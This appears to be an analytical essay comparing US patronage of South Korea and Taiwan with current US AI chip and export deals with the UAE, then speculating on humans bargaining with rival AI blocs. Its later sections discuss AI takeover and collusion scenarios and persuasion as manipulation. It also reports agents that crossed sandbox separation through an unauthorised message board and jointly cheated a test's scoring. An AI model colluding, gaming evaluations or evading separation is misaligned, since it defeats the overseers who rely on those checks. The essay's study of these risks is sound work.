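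Taiwan, by contrast, has come to depend more on American buyers since the 1980s. The United States bought about $198 billion of Taiwanese goods in 2025, almost a third of Taiwan's exports and equal to about 22% of its output, up from perhaps 17% in 1980. Much of this trade is in AI servers, which contain expensive imported parts. If the sales stopped, Taiwan would therefore lose less than their full value, but the loss would still be severe.

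South Korea's financial dependence on the United States is less visible. In *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.–Korea Dependence*, Baek, Moon and Lee (2026) use monthly data from 2009 to 2025 to trace how shocks pass between the two economies. When American interest rates rise unexpectedly, Korean economic activity weakens and Korea's central bank raises its own rate. American financial conditions affect South Korea more than Korean conditions affect the United States. The links through production and housing are weaker. Many countries that were never American clients face the same problem, so this part of South Korea's dependence comes more from the size of American finance than from patronage.

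Wealth has reduced military dependence less than other kinds. South Korea could pay for a much larger army, but it still relies on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea's. In one survey, nearly 77% of South Koreans thought the country needed nuclear weapons of its own, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). In the fact sheet of November 2025, Washington approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea can now easily afford a plant like the French one Park cancelled fifty years earlier, but it still seeks American consent.

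## Countries courted by the United States and China for AI

The United States and China are the two main AI powers, states that, with their companies, supply advanced AI to other countries. Each wants foreign governments to build on its technology rather than its rival's. Since 2023, American companies have needed licences to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf states. The Gulf states therefore need American consent to get these chips, much as South Korea still seeks American consent before enriching uranium.

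The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows most clearly how far the old pattern of American patronage is recurring. Like South Korea in the 1960s, it hosts American forces, faces a hostile neighbour, and received economic favours after helping the United States in a war. But the UAE is already rich, and it is investing far more in the United States than American companies are investing in it.

### What the United States offers

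In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to sell American AI abroad. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists the programme's aims as stronger ties with allies and "continued technological dominance". Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care. American officials then present the approved packages to foreign buyers. Approved groups also get faster reviews of export licences and priority for federal financing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*.

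The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications when the call closed. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". From 30 November companies can also seek support for a single deal without offering a full package.

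A package can be on the list even if no one abroad has bought it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would deserve little credit for any gains the buyers made.

The chip agreements with Gulf states have gone further. Trump announced the main ones on a visit there in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026, the department dropped the licence requirement for approved buyers in the UAE.

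A third American offer concerns supply chains. In December 2025 South Korea, Japan, Singapore and several other countries signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Qatar and the UAE joined the next month. Signatories promise to cooperate on everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and to rely less on suppliers they do not trust, which in practice mostly means China. The declaration is not binding and does not guarantee anyone chips. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

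### What China offers

China's most widely available offer is open-weight models, which companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish for anyone to download for free and run on their own computers. A buyer of a hosted model instead sends each request to computers that the supplier controls. China's government promoted open models in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which also called for helping developing countries build AI infrastructure.

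Chinese companies sell that infrastructure too. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025. They have had less to offer in chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers only a few thousand older-model Ascend chips, and that the UAE had shown little interest.

American pressure also makes Chinese chips risky to buy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies everywhere that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of them for a national AI project, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

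### Chips promised and delivered to the UAE

In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. The chips would fill a campus near Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt group of data centres costing $30 billion.

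Deliveries took a year to begin. The Emirati ambassador in Washington announced on 8 May 2026 that a "first batch" had arrived, but did not say how many chips it contained (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). G42's 2025 licence covered about 35,000 chips, only about a third of the 100,000 it had hoped to receive each year. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned power.

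The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the need for licences for advanced chips from 10 July for Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The rule mentions the UAE's "key role" in the American military campaign against Iran, so the exemption was at least partly a reward for help in a war, as South Korea's Vietnam contracts had been.

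Construction has kept roughly to schedule. Khazna, which is building the campus, said in August that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity to customers this year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National's opinion article *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still listed the first 200 megawatts as expected this year and said everything beyond Stargate existed only on paper.

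### Who runs the data centres and what the UAE gives in return

G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, and Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in it. Emiratis will therefore own much of the site, but Americans will run the computers and, under the preliminary agreement, use most of the chips.

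The UAE's concessions included agreeing to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Alibaba's new site in Dubai suggests that the promise about China did not cover all Chinese computing. The UAE also accepted joint oversight of the chips, and American export officers work in the country.

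The United Arab Emirates' best-known pledge is to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which is about $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of Emirati output. By comparison, South Korea's 2025 agreement limits its cash investments to about 1% of output a year. But not all of the $1.4 trillion is the price of chips. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) describes the pledge as covering energy and manufacturing as well as AI, and Emirati state funds, which expect to earn a return, would have invested much of their oil money in the United States anyway.

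The UAE also has to supply the electricity. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times what all the country's data centres use now. A new project to provide a steady gigawatt from solar panels and batteries costs $6.1 billion.

The alliance with Washington has also exposed the data centres to attack. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March 2026 it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April its armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Emirati officials are now considering spreading the rest of the campus across several sites, some underground. Spreading it out would be safer but more expensive,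 and large training runs work best when chips are close together.

### The condition that G42 become American

G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again. The rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. Export lawyers interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition. It might require only registering in an American state, or it might require selling a majority of the company.

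If G42 were an American company, it would be less valuable to some of its customers. It sells "sovereign AI", which lets a government use G42's computers while keeping legal control of its own data. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold anywhere in the world, so G42 could no longer credibly promise that control.

Emirati leaders have some leverage. Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose money if G42 could not get chips, and both have influence in Washington. Emirati funds have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the United States wants to keep its bases there. But none of these would replace the chips if Washington refused to supply them. The ambassador further weakened his country's bargaining position by publicly ruling out other suppliers when he declared that it was "all in on American tech" and not hedging.

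### What local firms have learned and gained

Emirati engineers were building AI models before the 2025 agreements. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon model in 2023. The state oil company, ADNOC, has worked with the Emirati company AIQ on ENERGYai, a system built around a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Running data centres seems to be giving local firms another skill they can sell. Core42 has arranged $550 million of financing from HSBC to expand in the United States and Europe, with data centres planned or under way in Italy and France. This is a little like Hyundai taking skills it learned on American military contracts to Saudi Arabia. But a bank will lend against contracts whether or not the borrower has mastered the technology, so the loans are stronger evidence that Core42 has customers than that its staff are skilled.

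ADNOC may learn less from its newest partnership, because OpenAI will build the models while ADNOC's engineers learn to use the system. On 2 November 2026, ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate planning, production and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC expects to prepare complex field plans in hours instead of months, and its engineers will still make the main decisions.

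There is no good evidence yet that any of this has made the UAE richer, and it is too early to expect it. ADNOC's time savings are a forecast. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (The National, 2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 64% of working-age people in the UAE used AI by the end of 2025. That figure measures use rather than income, and it predates the first batch of chips. The rest of the evidence is announcements, loans and unfinished buildings.

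### What would stop working after a cut-off

A country can depend on an AI power for chips, for hosted models, and for updates and permissions. The table gives estimates of what the UAE would lose if the United States or its companies withdrew each one.

| Dependence | What would stop | How soon | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New data centres, then replacements for broken chips | Months for expansion, years for existing services | A limited supply from China |
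| Hosted models | Every service that sends requests to the supplier | Minutes to days | Open models on local computers |
| Updates and permissions | Security fixes, technical support and approved shipments | Weeks to months, or on the date a permission expires | Local engineers, for some of the work |

An embargo on chips works slowly because installed chips would keep working after a cut-off. If the UAE had 35,000 chips and 5% failed each year without being replaced, about 28,500 would still run after four years. The larger loss would come from falling behind other countries, whose new chips would be much faster by then.

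A provider can cut off access to a hosted model almost at once. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian company. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. ADNOC could still pump oil if it lost OpenAI's platform, but departments that relied on shared plans would have to return to older software and slower methods. Fewer employees would remember how to use these the longer the departments had used the platform.

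Having the computers in the UAE would help the country only partly. The government could seize a data centre, but OpenAI could lock its models first, and the UAE would be unlikely to get more American chips afterwards.

Permissions are less visible than the other two kinds of dependence, but they govern both. The licence rules cover advanced chips and some of the related software and technical information. If G42's approval lapsed in April 2027, what it already had would keep working at first. But it would need a licence to receive more chips, and American officials could delay the licence or attach conditions. Losing software support would become more serious over time, as hackers found weaknesses that nobody had fixed.

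Countries can also lose AI projects or services for reasons other than politics, such as cost or war. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI paused a project in Britain because energy was expensive and dropped a site in Norway. Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September, six months after the Iranian strikes.

### How much open models help

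Open models give countries a viable alternative to hosted ones. Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a supplier that refuses to sell its newest model can delay a customer by about four months.

The gap also limits what the supplier can charge. Suppose a hosted model saves a company $100 million a year. An open model would save it $90 million but cost $5 million more to run, for a net saving of $85 million. The supplier can then charge up to about $15 million a year, plus something for the trouble of switching, before the company would do better with the open model. Without the open model, the supplier could charge almost $100 million. The gap limits political demands in the same way, since a government will give up only so much to stay four months ahead.

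The UAE has already used this option. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built from one of Alibaba's open models. The promise to cut AI ties with China did not prevent this, probably because downloading a published model requires no continuing tie. Alibaba cannot take back a model that others have copied, though it could stop releasing new ones.

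Running an open model still takes chips, though not always many. A model the size of ENERGYai's, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 gigabytes and would fit in a single GB300's memory. A country that lost both its hosted models and its chip supply could therefore keep its most important services running for years on the chips it had. But it could not serve millions more users or train a model to rival the best American ones.

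The UAE's alternative to American chips is much worse than its alternative to American models. Huawei can offer far fewer chips than Nvidia, and the UAE might lose its American supply if it accepted them. South Korea is in a stronger position because its companies make the memory that Nvidia's chips need.

### Whether Washington wants productive clients or customers

In the 1960s American officials wanted South Korea and Taiwan to become more productive. Today's AI export programme, by contrast, is meant to support American jobs and help ensure that the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, according to the International Trade Administration's call for proposals. At least 51% of the hardware in a package, by value, should normally come from the United States. Officials judge each proposal by American interests, and a proposal is stronger if it might win a customer away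 from China.

A country that is only a customer can still become more productive. Chips are capital goods, whereas most of the aid Taiwan received was raw materials. A hospital or oil company that uses American AI well will gain even if the seller cares only about the sale. Foreign companies can also join the American groups, unless they are tied to China or another country of concern, so some could sell through the programme as well as buy.

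The chip agreement with the UAE leaves more room for production than the export programme does. Officials in both countries expect data centres in Abu Dhabi to serve customers across Asia and Africa. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). But if American companies get four-fifths of the chips, they will make most of those sales, and the UAE will earn mainly from electricity, buildings and its shares in the companies.

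Washington seems willing to let the UAE become productive as long as American companies keep control of the technology. It awarded Hyundai contracts in Vietnam without requiring it to become American first. A Korean construction company did not threaten American industry in 1966, but G42 wants to sell some of the same services as Microsoft and Amazon, and American officials worry that its chips could reach China. South Korea and Taiwan had about two decades to build up their exporters before Washington treated them as competitors, while G42 has until April 2027 to satisfy the Commerce Department and has not yet opened its largest data centre.

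## People courted by rival coalitions of AI systems

In the Gulf, people still run the governments and companies that act as patrons. AI systems might one day become patrons themselves, but they would first have to form an AI bloc, a coalition that acts together and controls its own resources. No such bloc exists, and perhaps none ever will, so any account of how blocs would behave is speculation. But if several blocs competed for influence and each gained from human support, people might be in roughly the position that South Korea and Taiwan were in with the United States.

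Few if any authors seem to have made this comparison. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, come close in a footnote to *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that people could grow rich by trading with AI systems, as poor countries have by trading with rich ones, and cite Joe Studwell's *How Asia Works* (2013). But by their own summary, Studwell credits East Asia's growth to intervention in farming, manufacturing and finance, so his book only weakly supports the idea that trade alone would be enough. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, names South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that could use America's need for help against China to secure access to advanced AI. It concerns bargaining between states, not with AI blocs.

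### What people could offer

An AI bloc would court people only if they had something it could not get more cheaply elsewhere. The table lists the main possibilities.

| What people could offer | Why a bloc might want it | What would end its value |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | People and their companies own the computers, land and factories | The bloc acquires enough of its own |
| Political authority | Governments can grant rights and permits, and can send police or soldiers | Officials can no longer enforce their decisions |
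| Physical work | People can repair machines and build power stations | Robots do the work more cheaply |
| Sites and energy | Data centres need land, electricity and cooling | The bloc builds its own supply, or wants the energy that people use |
| Legitimacy | People cooperate more readily with a power they accept | The bloc no longer needs their cooperation |

Nobody can date these changes with confidence, but ownership could lose its value first. Salib and Goldstein point out that people now own all the computers, so an AI system that wanted computing power for its own goals would have to offer something for it, such as a new vaccine. This trade would last only until AI systems had bought whatever they valued more than people did. Leasing land instead of selling it would keep it valuable to its owner for longer, because the owner could bargain again when the lease ended, as long as a court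 could still evict the tenant.

Political authority might last longer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AI systems a reason to cooperate with people. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes letting them own their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the computers they run on. It predicts that AI systems would value the resulting legal order partly because it would protect them from each other. If so, rivalry between blocs could keep human courts useful even to blocs that had little to fear from people. But a court is useful only if someone enforces its rulings, and strong blocs might prefer to set up their own courts.

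The value of physical work depends on what AI systems are short of. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to become more efficient than people at every task the systems value. People could still find work through comparative advantage, by doing jobs for which they give up less than an AI system would. Suppose repairing a data centre would take computing time that an AI system could otherwise use to earn $500. If a person will do the repair for $300, the AI system saves $200 by hiring them, even if its own robots are faster.

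This works only if AI systems are short of something that people do not need. People can live without advanced chips, so a shortage of chips would make them worth hiring. A shortage of energy might not, because people need energy to live. If an AI system could earn $600 by using the energy that supports the repair worker for something else, it would do the repair itself for $500. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

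Energy could well be the tighter limit. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a possible future in which AI systems copy themselves until they use all the available energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might help build fusion reactors and end the shortage. That would help people only if the number of AI systems then grew more slowly than the energy supply.

### A bargaining example

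The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose two AI blocs want the same package of human support, made up of sites, workers and legal recognition. Bloc A values it at 100 units of goods a year and Bloc B at 60. Without a deal, people could produce 20 units for themselves.

Suppose coalition A values people's support at 100 and coalition B values it at 60. If A offers 30, B can offer 35, and the bidding continues until B stops at 60. A wins by offering slightly more, so people receive about 60 and A keeps about 40. The amount people receive depends on how much the losing coalition values their support. If A valued it at 1,000, people would still get only about 60, but if B valued it at 90, they would get about 90.

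If B drops out, A only has to offer slightly more than 20. People might still negotiate a better price, since A would lose a lot by walking away, but they could no longer count on 60. A could also pay B to stay out of the bidding. The table shows the results if A pays B 20.

| Situation | People receive | Bloc A keeps | Bloc B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocs compete | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B drops out | 20 | 80 | 0 |
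| A pays B not to bid | 20 | 60 | 20 |

If the two blocs collude, people lose 40, exactly what the blocs gain together. People could therefore match whatever A was willing to offer B, if they found out in time.

The example treats people as a single seller, but they have many governments and often disagree. If A needed only a few of the world's possible sites, countries would undercut each other until the price approached 20. South Korea got good terms for sending troops to Vietnam partly because few other countries offered Washington troops.

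The example also assumes that A cannot take what it wants. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the objection that the theory of gains from trade assumes both sides can choose to be left alone. If A could seize the package at a cost of 10, it would not pay 20 for it, let alone 60. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes more generally that trade makes people no more secure unless they already have guarantees that protect them.

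A rival bloc could supply such a guarantee. If B defended people to deny A their support, seizing the package might cost A 70, and paying 60 would be cheaper. South Korea and Taiwan likewise needed protection before they could profit from trade. But B would have to stay strong enough to fight, and it would want something in return.

### How income and dependence could rise together

Suppose that over ten years the value of human support doubles for both blocs, so A would pay up to 200 a year and B up to 120. People now receive about 120 a year. Meanwhile, they have closed their less profitable factories and forgotten how to do some kinds of work, so they could produce only 15 by themselves.

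The table measures dependence as people's income minus what they could produce alone. It compares their dependence with what it would have been if they had spent part of their earnings on power stations, factories and AI models under their own control.

| | Income from the winning bloc | What people could produce alone | Dependence | Dependence as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
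| Ten years later, own industry neglected | 120 | 15 | 105 | 88% |
| Ten years later, own industry built up | 120 | 70 | 50 | 42% |

Income doubles in both cases. But if people have neglected their own industry and the rivalry then ends, the remaining bloc could cut their income to about 15, less than they had before they met either bloc. If they have built up their industry, that bloc would have to offer at least 70.

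South Korea followed a path something like the last row, using its export earnings to build industries that could sell elsewhere. The example leaves out that people would have to consume less at first while they built. It also assumes that the blocs would allow such investment. Bloc A might pay people only if they used its technology exclusively, much as Washington made the UAE agree to cut AI ties with China.

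### The case for gaining from rivalry

Several powerful AI systems may be safer for people than one. *The Polarity Problem* argues that people are less likely to lose power if there are several superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, rather than just one. In the bargaining example, people receive three times as much when B is present.

Rivalry helps people only while the weaker bloc remains a serious bidder. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* says these countries need a credible alternative to relying on the United States, and that siding with China is the only one that makes sense. It also warns that they will lose leverage the longer they wait, because the United States will have pulled further ahead. If Bloc A pulled ahead of Bloc B in the same way, B might be able to offer only 50, then 30, and people's income would fall with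 B's offers even as A grew richer.

Salib and Goldstein make a different argument for optimism, which would apply even to a single AI system. They compare the gains from attack with those from repeated trade. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though mutual peace would leave both better off than mutual attack.

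"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because no court would survive a breach, but they could enforce small bargains. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides would have a reason to keep the peace.

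This result depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and say that including it would generally only require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. With their numbers, trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That limit is about 20% a year if the sides trade daily, which is easy to meet, but only about 0.7% a year if they trade monthly.

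A very patient AI system might still prefer to attack, because seized factories and land would also go on producing. In the model, the prize from an attack is fixed at 5,000, however long the winner can use it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that the longer the future an AI system takes into account, the lower the chance of success at which it would be willing to rebel.

Salib and Goldstein can answer that war also hurts the winner. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and people and AI systems would each have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more.

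By the same calculation, people could do very badly if AI systems grew stronger. If the AI side had a 90% chance of winning a war, it could expect to end up with 72% of all resources, and people could expect 8%. Peace would still benefit both, but people could get at most 28%. If the AI side were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, it would have no reason to offer people anything.

People could improve their position by keeping the ability to destroy something that AI systems need. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since most ordinary human computing does not need such chips. Rhee drew leverage from his weakness, but that would work less well here, because a bloc that did not care whether people survived would respond only if people threatened something it wanted.

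A bloc might also want its human clients to become more capable. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to invest in technologies that let people do new kinds of useful work, such as brain-computer interfaces, for the same reason that American companies build up workforces abroad. Washington had a similar interest in South Korea and Taiwan growing richer, since they could then pay for more of their own defence.

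But Washington could not increase the number of Koreans, whereas an AI bloc could copy its own systems. It would train people only if that cost less than running another copy or building another robot. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems an unrestricted right to copy themselves, and they suggest stopping AI systems from improving at some tasks that people still do better. People might struggle to enforce such rules on a bloc they relied on for most of their income. Rival blocs could help, because each would have a reason to report another that broke the rules to get ahead.

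### Whether human work would still matter

South Koreans and Taiwanese grew rich largely by becoming more productive, as factories competed for workers and firms such as Jinbao learned new skills. An AI bloc that rented land and bought legal recognition might pay well without teaching people anything.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine 2025) argues that advanced AI will remove the incentive for powerful people and institutions to invest in everyone else. It compares AI to oil or mineral wealth, which lets rulers neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax citizens' work. Doner and colleagues' theory of South Korea and Taiwan starts from the opposite condition, rulers without oil.

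Drago and Laine's argument also bears on who would receive the 60 units in the bargaining example. A bloc that wanted sites and permits would deal mainly with governments. A government with that income could do without much of its tax revenue, and AI systems might replace many of its workers and soldiers. It could then share the money among its supporters, as Rhee did with cheap dollars. National income might rise several times over while most people gained little.

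Some resource-rich countries have avoided this. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the revenue. This suggests that people could share in payments from AI blocs if they had strong political rights before the money arrived. But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, which gives them influence between elections. A government that could run both with AI systems could ignore voters at less risk.

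*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the systems that run society even without a sudden leap in technology or a hostile AI. Companies listen to workers, and governments listen to citizens, partly because they need them. If AI systems gradually took over more of the work, that reason would weaken, even if nobody intended it to. Rivalry could speed this up, because a bloc that waited for human managers to approve each decision would fall behind one that did not.

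*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, says such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, or if voters reacted to early losses by restricting AI, people would have more time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people could keep their influence with enough research, regulation and international coordination.

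Work for other people could also remain valuable. Salib and Goldstein note that when some goods become much cheaper, people may spend a larger share of their income on services that still need human labour. If AI made food and clothing almost free, for example, families might spend more on nurses and music teachers, and nurses could earn more without becoming more productive. This would help only if customers had a source of income and preferred a human nurse to a cheap and competent machine. An AI bloc would also have no reason to keep paying nurses who cared only for other people.

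### Whether AI blocs would settle with each other

Rival blocs might decide they would gain more by dividing what people own than by bidding for it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum essay, argues that powerful groups that hate each other can still exploit weaker ones together, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with anyone else.

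The essay describes a hypothetical member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. He offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection and a share of the profits. His offer is reasonable, and the nation considers it. But the two nations meet many times before he is next invited to talk. Both learn of his plan, and the enemy makes a counter-offer that he could not have matched. The nations then agree to exploit the tribe together.

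In the bargaining example, people could afford to match any payment that A made to keep B out. The essay suggests they might still fail to do so, because the blocs might exchange thousands of offers before people had heard of the deal and agreed on a reply. Governments can abandon clients in this way too, as Washington did when it opened relations with Beijing, although Taiwan kept its access to American buyers.

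AI blocs might also reach settlements that last longer than those between states. Washington and Beijing remained rivals after the 1970s, so Taiwan regained some of its importance to the United States. The essay suggests that advanced AI systems could inspect each other's code to check whether a promise was sincere. They could even build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, and hand over their resources to it. That would permanently end the rivalry that had given people leverage.

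Commenters on the essay challenged its history. One replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other instead of cooperating, and that the fate of Native American peoples varied widely, probably in part because of which colonists they had allied with. When the essay's author asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off, the commenter did not claim that they generally had. On that evidence, choosing the right patron might reduce people's losses without making them rich.

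The same commenter thought that AI systems which partly shared human goals would naturally side with people, while the others might form an opposing coalition. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes AI systems negotiating a common set of goals because competition between them could harm the people they served. A settlement between blocs therefore need not hurt people, but that would depend on whether any of the AI systems negotiating it cared about them or served someone who did.

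Another commenter argued that engineers could prevent collusion by giving each AI system one small task at a time and erasing its memory afterwards. An incident in July 2026 suggests that separating AI systems may be harder than it sounds. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, used an unauthorised message board. They developed a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheat.

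These agents all came from one company and were trying to cheat on the same test, so they had little reason to compete. They owned nothing and were not a bloc. The incident shows that separation can fail, but it gives little evidence about whether AI systems with conflicting goals would keep a bargain.

### Persuasion instead of payment

A bloc might also win support by persuading people instead of paying them. In the example, A has to offer about 60 because people can see that B's offer is nearly as good. If A could convince them that B was dangerous, they might accept 30.

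AI systems can already be very persuasive in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the topic, prepared in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus. They were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

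Giving to a well-known charity is a much smaller decision than handing over land or political authority, which many people would consider for months. The AI systems in the experiments also weren't acting for blocs with their own interests. And persuasion doesn't always harm the people persuaded. In James Lee's account, American officials helped Taiwan by persuading its leaders that economic growth served their own aims.

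Competition could offer some protection here too, because B would have a strong reason to expose A's lies. But if both blocs argued better than any person, people would still have to judge between them and might be persuaded by the less honest one.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they could produce large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. A government dealing with a bloc could insist on similar limits and take its time over each offer, but only if the bloc needed the government's agreement badly enough to accept those terms.
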